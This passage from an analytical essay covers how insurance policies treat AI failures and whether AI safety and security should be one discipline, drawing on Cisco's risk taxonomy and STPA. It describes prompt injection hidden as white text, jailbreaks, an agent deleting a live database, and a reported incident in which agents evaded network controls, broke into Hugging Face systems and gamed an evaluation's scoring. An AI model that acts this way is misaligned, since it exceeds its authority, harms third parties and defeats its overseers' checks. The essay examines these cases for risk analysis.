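Lyons still describes the fights over the new exclusions as "coming", so the best guide to how courts will interpret them is how they have interpreted older ones. ProgramBusiness' *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Draw Scrutiny as Litigation Expands* explains that courts generally read exclusions narrowly and that an insurer may have to defend a lawsuit that mixes AI with other allegations. Suppose a family sues the chatbot's developer both for the chatbot's answer and for ignoring a neighbor's warning about the user. The insurer might have to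 pay for the developer's defense because the complaint about the warning doesn't depend on AI, but it could still refuse to pay damages for the answer.

### Policies that name AI

Other insurers have explicitly added AI to their cover. In March 2024, Coalition (2024) announced an endorsement, or policy amendment, that adds an "AI security event" to the policy's definition of a security failure or data breach. In such an event, AI causes a computer security failure. The endorsement also covers fraudulent payment instructions that use deepfakes. Coalition later made explicit AI cover part of its basic policy.

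Coalition's *Active Insurance is Built to Dominate the AI Risk Landscape* (2026) separates AI as a "vector", the route a threat takes, from AI as a "peril", the cause of the loss. A scammer who imitates an executive's voice uses AI as a vector, while an agent that accidentally deletes a database is a peril. Coalition presents its insurance as designed to cover both. It also lists an outage at an AI customer-service tool as covered. This seems broader than the 2022 specimen, which excludes breakdowns at many outside providers unless the provider itself had a security failure.

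Coalition says it changed its wording partly because of concerns about hallucinations. But its table of covered claims doesn't list false promises to customers, and an "AI security event" still requires a failure of security, which the chatbot that invented a refund policy didn't cause. Coalition's statement is also marketing, and coverage would depend on the insurance policy itself.

Dedicated AI policies come closer to covering plain errors. Armilla, a Toronto company, sells and manages policies for insurers at Lloyd's of London. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that Armilla's product with the insurer Chaucer covers legal defense and liability for hallucinations, "model drift" (performance worsening over time) and other departures from expected behavior. By March 2026, Armilla offered limits of up to $25 million per organization, with more cover for generative AI and agents, according to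 FF News' *Armilla AI Raises Lloyd's-Backed Coverage to $25M* (2026).

However, a single mistake isn't enough to trigger this cover. Armilla's *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors* gives the example of a chatbot whose accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. If the chatbot answers 1,000 questions a month, it makes about 50 mistakes a month before the decline and 150 after it. The policy could pay after the decline but not before. The trigger depends on a measurement made before the policy starts, not on an attacker or lost data. If the furniture shop's chatbot had promised ninety days since its first day, the insurer could say that it was performing as expected.

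Munich Re sells insurance that backs a developer's promise that a model will reach a stated level of performance. aicentral's *The coverage gap* reports that Munich Re's HSB division has also launched AI liability insurance for small and medium businesses.

### The five cases under three policies

The table applies when the cyber policy covers system failures and neither the cyber nor the E&O policy excludes AI. The dedicated policy covers only claims by outsiders, as Armilla's 2025 product does.

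| Case | Policyholder | Cyber | E&O | Dedicated AI liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | The chatbot's developer | Probably not, since these policies exclude bodily injury | Uncertain, since many policies exclude injury | Possible, if the policy covers injury |
| Forwarded mail | The woman's employer | Yes | Only if a client sues over its services | Only if somebody sues over the assistant's failure |
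| Invented refund | The furniture shop | No | Possible, if the shop has E&O | Only if the chatbot fell below expectations |
| Invented package | The second programmer's employer | Yes, once the malicious code is installed | Only if a client sues over its services | Only if somebody sues over the assistant's failure |
| Deleted database | The company that used the agent | Yes, for its own losses | Only if a client sues over its services | Only if somebody sues over the agent's failure |

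The cyber policy best fits the forwarded mail and the invented package, which both involve a criminal or an intruder. It fits the invented refund worst. Coalition's specimen policy excludes most liability under contracts and any "false, unlawful, deceptive" trade practice, and Beazley's 2021 form excludes price discounts beyond the expected amount. Even a generous E&O policy might not help the shop with one sofa, because the refund may be less than the deductible. The claim in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* was for negligent misrepresentation, the sort of mistake E&O insures, but a company would need many such claims before insurance made much difference.

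Customers may sue the makers of AI assistants and agents because a product didn't do its job, even though the makers lost no data of their own. Technology errors and omissions (E&O) insurance is the natural policy for those claims, whether a hidden instruction caused the failure or the product made its own mistake.

### One deletion, with and without an attacker

An example with invented figures shows how much the cause can matter. The furniture chain loses its order tables, and its website is down for two days. A supplier that kept its stock records in the same database sues the chain for negligence. In one version, a criminal hid an instruction to delete the tables in a document the agent read. In the other, the agent mistook the tables for leftovers from a test.

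The chain has a cyber policy with triggers like those in Coalition's 2022 specimen policy, and it pays the first $10,000 of any loss itself. The last column shows a cheaper policy that doesn't cover system failures.

| Cost | Amount | Attack, either policy | Mistake, with system-failure cover | Mistake, without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring the data | $40,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 | $0 |
| Lost income after the waiting period | $120,000 | $120,000 | $120,000 | $0 |
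| Investigation | $30,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| The supplier's claim | $60,000 | $60,000 | $0 | $0 |
| The chain's own share | | −$10,000 | −$10,000 | −$10,000 |
| Insurer pays | $250,000 in costs | $240,000 | $180,000 | $20,000 |

The insurer pays for the investigation in every version because Coalition's wording covers the response to a "suspected" security failure. On Monday morning the chain reasonably suspects an intruder, and it doesn't lose this cover when the analyst finds on Wednesday that there was no intruder.

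The chain would have good reason to argue that the mistake was itself a security failure, on the grounds that the agent exceeded its authority and that a password with too many permissions is a failure of security. The insurer would reply that nothing broke through the company's defenses. If the chain won, it would gain $60,000 under the broader policy and $220,000 under the cheaper one. The specimen's definition of a systems failure excludes planned maintenance and design failures in other companies' software, so under the broader policy the insurer might also argue that one of these exclusions applies to the agent's mistake. If that argument succeeded, the chain could lose most of the $180,000.

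### Why insurers exclude AI errors

Insurers rely on most policyholders not having a loss at the same time. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an insurer has 10,000 customers and each has a 1% chance of losing $100,000 in a year. If their losses are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims, or $10 million, and will rarely have more than 130. Now suppose that all the customers use the same model, which has a 1% chance each year of a fault that costs each of them $100,000. The average is still $10 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion in a bad one. Premiums of $12 million a year would comfortably cover the independent losses, but the shared fault could bankrupt the insurer.

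Lyons gives the example of a badly adjusted vision system on a production line, which could pass an entire defective run and lead to thousands of identical claims instead of one. Verisk's forms might not exclude these claims, because they apply to systems that can "create content or responses", and a camera that sorts good parts from bad may not do that.

Insurers also have few past losses to learn from. A fault with a 10% chance of occurring each year has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of not occurring in five years, so a few years without it don't show that the risk is small. Cyber insurers' usual checks may not help either. In an interview described in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally says that standard cyber controls didn't help in 92% of AI incidents. Her company, DLTASKOP, aims to sell insurers evidence for pricing AI risk, so she benefits if they find the old checks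 inadequate. But her claim is plausible for errors, since stronger staff passwords would not have corrected the refund policy.

These are good reasons to limit how much AI risk an insurer takes on, but weaker reasons to cover attacks and exclude accidents. One hidden instruction on a popular website could affect everyone who uses the same assistant, just as a bad update could. Insurers do have a longer record of claims for hacking than for hallucinations. They also have reason to worry about insuring quality. If an insurer paid for every wrong answer, a shop could install the cheapest chatbot and leave the insurer to pay for its mistakes. Armilla addresses this by paying only when a model performs worse than it did at the start.

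### Gaps that buyers don't see

Critics reply that exclusions leave companies without cover they think they have. According to aicentral, an insurer can attach an exclusion to an existing policy at renewal without separately telling the company that the policy now covers less. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, tells insurance brokers that most of their clients haven't checked whether they're covered. A company may not know that it uses AI, since suppliers have added it to ordinary office software.

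The jailbreak case has the worst gap in coverage. If the gas killed a neighbor, the developer's cyber policy would probably exclude the death as a bodily injury, and many E&O policies would too. General liability insurance is meant to cover such claims, but the CG 40 47 endorsement excludes them when they arise out of generative AI. A developer with all three policies could therefore have no coverage for the death, and the family might recover little if the developer was small.

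Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, think worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They argue that several kinds of silent liability insurance already cover AI, and they expect explicit AI cover to grow as cyber insurance did, from small beginnings to a $16.6 billion business in the United States. They may well be right over ten or twenty years, but that doesn't help a company whose policy changes this January. Rosanes points out that businesses could already buy separate cyber insurance when Verisk's forms began to deal with cyber risk. For AI, by contrast, Trades Coverage found no "admitted" product (one from a state-licensed insurer) to replace the cover that Verisk's exclusions remove.

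Broad exclusions also remove one of insurance's more useful effects. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that companies adopt safer practices to get lower premiums, and that these practices can become industry standards. For example, an insurer could charge less if an agent's password doesn't let it delete live tables. An insurer with an absolute exclusion has no reason to ask what the password allows.

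A policy with an exclusion the buyer understands is still better than one that doesn't mention AI and leads to a lawsuit, because the buyer can look for other cover or keep the AI away from risky work. Insurers could help buyers understand the new policy by showing them at renewal how it would treat a few ordinary failures. Coalition already publishes a table of such examples. Many buyers would learn more from a row about a chatbot that promises a refund the shop doesn't offer than from the definition of a security failure.

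## Should AI safety and AI security be one discipline?

People who want to join AI safety and AI security may be proposing a shared vocabulary for both kinds of failure, a single field of research, or a single team. *Safety and Security*, a chapter on hazardous technologies, similarly separates concepts, technical methods and management practice. The three proposals need separate arguments, because a company could adopt a shared vocabulary and still keep two teams.

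Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, argue that anyone managing AI risk has to pursue two sets of aims, whatever the aims are called. They divide these aims as the direction test does, into protecting people from the system and protecting the system from people. They worry that people who pursue one set will forget the other, but they stop short of calling for the two disciplines to merge.

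If academics campaign for "AI safety" rules and assume these cover attacks, officials who use "safety" in its narrow sense could write rules that leave attacks out. Something similar happened with medical devices. The US Food and Drug Administration already required manufacturers to manage safety risks, but in 2014 it had to issue guidance telling them to consider cybersecurity as well, and Congress passed a law on it in 2022.

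Qi and colleagues also searched Meta's 2023 technical report on its Llama 2 models and found "safety" 299 times and "security" five times. This is weaker evidence, since a report can describe attacks on a model without using the word "security". But they add that all five uses were general and that such reports seldom systematically discuss models' vulnerability to attack.

### One word or two

Qi and colleagues' main precedent for using separate terms is nuclear diplomacy. Negotiators dealt with nuclear safety and nuclear security separately, and each field developed its own laws and practices for sharing information. The United States often found safety technology easier to share with other countries, because explaining its security measures could have exposed weaknesses in its systems. It could share safety technology while withholding details of its security measures only if both sides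 knew where the line was. Chinese and Russian, however, use a single word for both safety and security.

Governments could have the same difficulty with AI. They could exchange tests for hallucination at little risk, but a collection of working jailbreaks would help anyone who stole it. An agreement on "AI safety" would need to specify which of these it covered.

The comparison with nuclear plants has limits, because a plant can keep strangers outside a fence, while a public chatbot receives input from honest users and attackers through the same text box. Even in the nuclear field, the International Atomic Energy Agency has suggested that the safety and security communities would benefit from working together more.

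A single word can also affect budgets. Clements and colleagues warn that a manager might refuse money for security because "Seguridad is already funded", or might see the word in somebody's job title and assume that person covers everything. *For Policy's Sake*, a forum post by a lawyer who works on AI governance for a large European company, describes a related confusion among regulators. Most of the policymakers the lawyer had spoken to had never heard of mechanistic interpretability (research into how a model works internally) and thought of alignment as a kind of security ideal. Officials with that view might respond to a badly aligned model by demanding better protection against hackers. The post gives one person's impression, but it fits the concern Qi and colleagues raise.

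The lawyer anticipates the objection that strict definitions will reinforce silos. That is a reasonable worry about departments, but a poor reason to give up a useful word. Fire wardens and night guards can share an office and still use different words for fires and burglaries. The case for keeping two words is strong, because a single word makes it easier to overlook half of the work and doesn't bring the people who do it closer together.

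### Cisco's merged taxonomy

A company can keep both terms, "AI safety" and "AI security", and still put all its AI risks on one list, such as the one Cisco published on December 16, 2025, according to Axios' *Cisco lays out new framework for securing AI* (2025). Cisco's *The New Baseline for AI Security* calls the two "inseparable" because an attack such as a planted instruction often ends in a safety failure such as a harmful answer.

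*Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) defines AI security as ensuring accountability and protecting AI systems from unauthorized use, attacks on availability and loss of integrity. It defines AI safety as helping to ensure that AI systems behave ethically, reliably, fairly, transparently and in line with human values. An earlier version, Cisco's *AI Security and Safety Taxonomy*, defined safety as preventing harm from "unintended consequences", but the newer definition does not mention intent.

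The list of technical threats has four levels, which the forwarded-mail case can illustrate:

- An objective is what the attacker wants. There are 19, and the hotel page's owner is pursuing "goal hijacking".
- A technique is the general method, here indirect prompt injection. There are 40.
- A subtechnique is a variant of the method, such as disguising the instruction. There are 112.
- A procedure is the exact recipe, here white text on a white background. Cisco doesn't catalog these, because there are too many and they change too fast.

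Cisco expects executives to work with the objectives, security leaders with the techniques, and engineers and researchers with the subtechniques. Teams that test systems by attacking them would use the procedures.

Harmful content has its own list of 25 categories in five groups. The largest group, with 16 categories, covers physical, psychological and social harm, including weapons and self-harm. Hallucination is in a group called "integrity compromise", together with unauthorized medical, legal and financial advice.

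Chang and colleagues acknowledge that harmful content doesn't always come from an attack. But their full taxonomy makes all 25 categories subtechniques under a single objective, "Harmful / Misleading / Inaccurate Content", and they define objectives as the goals of attackers. The taxonomy therefore classifies the furniture shop's invented refund policy as a variant of an attack technique serving an attacker's goal, although there was no attack and nobody wanted the result.

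Cisco's definition of safety includes fairness, but none of the 25 categories covers unfair decisions. A hiring model that marks women down without producing any hateful text would be unsafe under that definition but fit no obvious category.

### Accidents in a list of attackers' goals

The first version also had no entry that fit the deleted database well. The closest is "insufficient access controls", which Cisco files under unauthorized access. That entry describes the password but not the agent's misreading.

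About nine months later, Cisco added an objective for such cases. Cisco's *Evolving With Agentic Risk* calls this objective "agentic autonomy failures" and divides it into three techniques. In excessive agency, the agent exceeds its authority. In goal drift, it substitutes another goal or quietly adds work that nobody authorized. In reward hacking, it pursues the appearance of success, for instance by gaming the measure people use to judge it. Cisco classifies the Replit deletion as excessive agency.

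| Case | Entry in the 2025 version | Change in the second version |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | Jailbreak, with weapons as the content category | Jailbreaks move to goal hijacking |
| Forwarded mail | Goal hijacking | None announced |
| Invented refund | Hallucination | None announced |
| Invented package | Hallucination, then a malicious package | None announced |
| Deleted database | No clear entry | Excessive agency |

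Cisco merged jailbreaks with prompt injection because researchers disagreed about how to classify the hardest examples, which made the labels less reliable for training detection software. The lower levels of the taxonomy still record where the input came from and which defenses apply. This seems a sensible way to merge categories because it keeps the useful differences.

The numbering is less sensible, because OB-002 was the code for jailbreaks in the first version and is the code for agentic autonomy failures in the second. A company that recorded a jailbreak under that code in January without noting the version could later misread its own entry as an accident.

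The second version also brings back the adversary test. If an agent changes its goal on its own, Cisco calls that goal drift, but if a user, an attacker or a poisoned document supplied the new goal, Cisco calls it goal hijacking. Cisco separates the two because they need different defenses. Even with a merged list, then, an analyst still has to find the cause before choosing the label.

One of Cisco's examples shows why some people want to drop the test. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that agents running with reduced safeguards had coordinated through an unauthorized message board, got around network controls and compromised part of the live infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Independent reviewers found that many of the agents recognized that this was outside their task, but kept looking for ways to influence how an evaluation called ExploitGym scored them. Hugging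 Face suffered a break-in, but it came from a failure of OpenAI's own agents rather than from a human attacker. Cisco classifies the incident as reward hacking and excessive agency, which fairly describes what the agents did, but Hugging Face's defenders would have needed the same logging and access controls as for any other intruder.

Cisco's ordering makes room for accidents by adding exceptions. Cisco's *Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework*, the page where people browse the taxonomy, still describes it as organized by attacker objective and attack technique. That suits a team planning simulated attacks, but it gives little help in choosing the large sample of honest questions a team would need to measure how often a chatbot misstates the refund policy.

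### Starting from the loss

Risks can also be grouped by what people stand to lose. In *Safety and Security Are Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Leveson (2020) notes that definitions are man-made and proposes judging them by how well they help people achieve their goals. She starts from a definition that covers both safety and security, and calls for methods of analysis that cover both.

The best-known method of this kind is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which engineers use widely in aviation and for self-driving vehicles. Analysts first identify unacceptable losses, then look for commands that could lead to them. A command can be dangerous if it is given, not given, given at the wrong time, continued too long or stopped too soon. The analysts look for causes only after they have identified these dangers. The security version follows the same steps but includes deliberate acts among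 the causes.

In the deleted-database case, the loss is the order records, and the dangerous command is one that deletes data from a live table. The agent might issue that command because it misread the tables, because somebody planted an instruction, or because a thief has its password. The company can block the command without having anticipated all three causes.

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA to an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar and can list events, change them and send email. In the paper's example, the user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the time of a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the reason in an email to colleagues. No attacker was involved, but a planted instruction could have caused the same leak.

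Doshi and colleagues list everyone the agent affects and what each of them values, then turn each value into a possible loss. The user could lose privacy, and the user's coworkers might not be told promptly when an event changes. The researchers then write a rule to prevent each loss. Every email must leave out details that should be kept private from the recipient, and the agent must email every attendee directly after it changes an event. Both rules are necessary, because an agent that never sent email would protect privacy but leave the coworkers unaware of changes.

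Software outside the agent would enforce the rules by checking each tool call before it runs. It would block some calls, require others, allow the harmless ones and ask the user about the rest. For this to work, each tool would have to label its data, for example as private or public.

Doshi and colleagues tested the idea in Alloy, a language for describing a system so that a program can search for sequences of steps that break its rules. The program quickly found private data leaking into an email when the rules were not enforced, but found no violations once they were. The agent could still move a meeting and notify everyone. Because the search covered only sequences up to a fixed length in a simplified description of the agent, the result is evidence that the rules work together, but not that a working product would obey them. The software to enforce the rules in real agents did not yet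 exist.

Attackers matter again when someone has to trust the labels, because a malicious tool could mark private data as public. Doshi and colleagues accept that an open market of tools would need further protection against this. They also recommend their approach for agents with narrow tasks, because precise requirements are difficult to state for an agent that can do anything.

STPA is less useful for the jailbreak. It can identify the loss (somebody is poisoned) and the dangerous action (the chatbot gives working directions). But text carries no label that distinguishes a forbidden paragraph from a scene in a novel, so the developer has to rely on a model or a classifier to judge it, and the user can keep rewording the request until that judgment fails. A method shared by safety and security therefore works well for deciding what a system must never do, but testing whether a safeguard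 will hold against a determined attacker takes other skills.

### Average cases and worst cases

The difference in skills is partly mathematical. Let θ stand for a model's learned numbers, *x* for an input and L(θ, *x*) for the error or harm that results. Qi and colleagues describe much safety work as an attempt to make the average harm small over inputs from ordinary use:

minimize over θ: E[L(θ, *x*)]

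Security work tries to limit the harm from the worst input that an attacker could choose:

minimize over θ: max L(θ, *x*)

AI safety and AI security can conflict. Adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs designed to fool it, can make the model harder to attack but less accurate in ordinary use. A hospital might then have to choose between a model that is harder to attack and one that reads ordinary scans more accurately.

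| | Ordinary scans read correctly | Tampered scans read correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 98% | 10% |
| Model B, after adversarial training | 90% | 60% |

If an attacker tampers with 10 of 10,000 scans, Model A makes about 209 errors and Model B about 1,003. Model B makes fewer errors only if the attacker tampers with more than about 14% of the scans. But the attacker might choose the few patients for whom a wrong reading would be fatal, and a count of errors wouldn't show that. The hospital has to decide which risk matters more, and it can't do that from a single score that combines the two results.

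Security and safety also have different standards of proof. Security researchers tend to discard a defense once a single well-designed attack gets past it. An invisible watermark in AI-generated text fails by that standard because a determined person can remove it, but Qi and colleagues point out that it can still be useful when nobody is trying to remove it. They also argue that training chatbots to refuse reduces accidental harm, even though jailbreaks show that it fails against attackers.

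They also use the security standard to defend research on jailbreaks that do little damage. Critics say that the bomb instructions a jailbroken chatbot gives are too naive to be dangerous. A security researcher can answer that a model's refusal is a protection like any other, and that it's better to learn how to defend it before models can provide more dangerous information. This is a good reason to study jailbreaks, though it doesn't show that each one is urgent.

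### Separate research budgets

Funders have sometimes separated safety from security in their rules. *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, a 2023 call for proposals from the US National Science Foundation (NSF), sought research on systems that stay reliable in unusual conditions and excluded work "on securing learning-enabled systems against adversaries". The program, a partnership with the philanthropic organizations Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, had a planned budget of $20 million over two years, and NSF later announced $10.9 million for it. Qi and colleagues contrast it with GARD, a program at the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, that has funded defenses against attacks on AI.

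Separating safety from security in this way can protect research in both fields. Lin and colleagues argue that clear categories help funders set priorities. The program made only about nine grants a year, and these could easily have gone to the better-established researchers on attacks if it had accepted their proposals. Another agency was already funding work on attacks, so the exclusion did little harm to security research as a whole.

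It does more harm to problems in between. In a proposal to study the invented package, measuring how often coding assistants repeat the same false name would fit the NSF call because it is research on reliability, but designing a check that a criminal can't pass would not, because that is research on adversaries. A funder interested only in attacks on AI systems might also refuse the proposal, since the criminal doesn't attack the assistant. The researcher might have to split the project or drop the part that makes the rest useful.

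Safety and security research should remain separate fields because their methods and standards of proof differ, but some funding should be reserved for subjects that need both. Qi and colleagues suggest malicious use as one such subject. Safety researchers train a model to refuse harmful requests, and security researchers have to stop attackers from getting around that training. Agents are another subject that needs both fields.

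### One team and the renamed institutes

Airlines and airports have long kept safety and security work separate. Safety staff enforce aircraft standards and flight procedures, while security staff screen passengers and reinforce cockpit doors. Qi and colleagues note that the two systems need different experts and resources.

Safety and security can also face different legal requirements. Menon and Vidalis observe that safety legislation emphasizes preventing accidents, while security legislation places much of its emphasis on detection and forensics. A breach can go unnoticed for months, whereas an accident is usually visible at once. AI weakens this contrast because its accidents can go unnoticed too. The furniture shop's chatbot can promise ninety days to hundreds of customers before anyone checks its answers against the policy, so the people responsible for its accuracy need some of the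 security team's monitoring habits.

Liability is another reason to record the cause of a failure separately, even if one team handles everything. Qi and colleagues suggest that an American court could hold a company liable for harm if it had no safeguards at all. But if the company followed best practice and a user deliberately got around its safeguards, the court might find that the user's act broke the link between the company and the harm.

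When Qi and colleagues wrote in May 2024, Britain and the United States had recently set up AI Safety Institutes, and a panel of the US National AI Advisory Committee had argued about how much the American one should cover. Both governments have since renamed their institutes. When Britain's became the AI Security Institute, the government said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, objected to dropping the focus on bias. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and the commerce secretary presented the change as a turn away from regulation.

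Both bodies still addressed risks that don't involve attackers afterward. In July 2025, the British institute announced the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for research on making AI systems behave as people intend. The American center's request for advice on securing agents also covered misaligned models that nobody had compromised. Research on misaligned models thus continued under the heading of security, but work on bias, which the British government had expressly excluded, did not.

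The renaming therefore only partly supports the fear that security will displace safety. The clearest loss came from a written exclusion, which a body called a safety institute could also have adopted. The medical-device rules had the opposite problem, since that safety regime needed separate measures before it dealt properly with attacks. Under either name, work that nobody has explicitly listed seems most at risk.

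A single team can work if its written duties cover both attacks and accidents and it employs people trained in each. Few companies could staff such a team well, so it makes more sense for most to keep separate specialists who examine each new system together before release, starting from the same list of unacceptable losses. The security staff can then ask who might want to cause each loss, while the safety staff ask how it could happen by accident.
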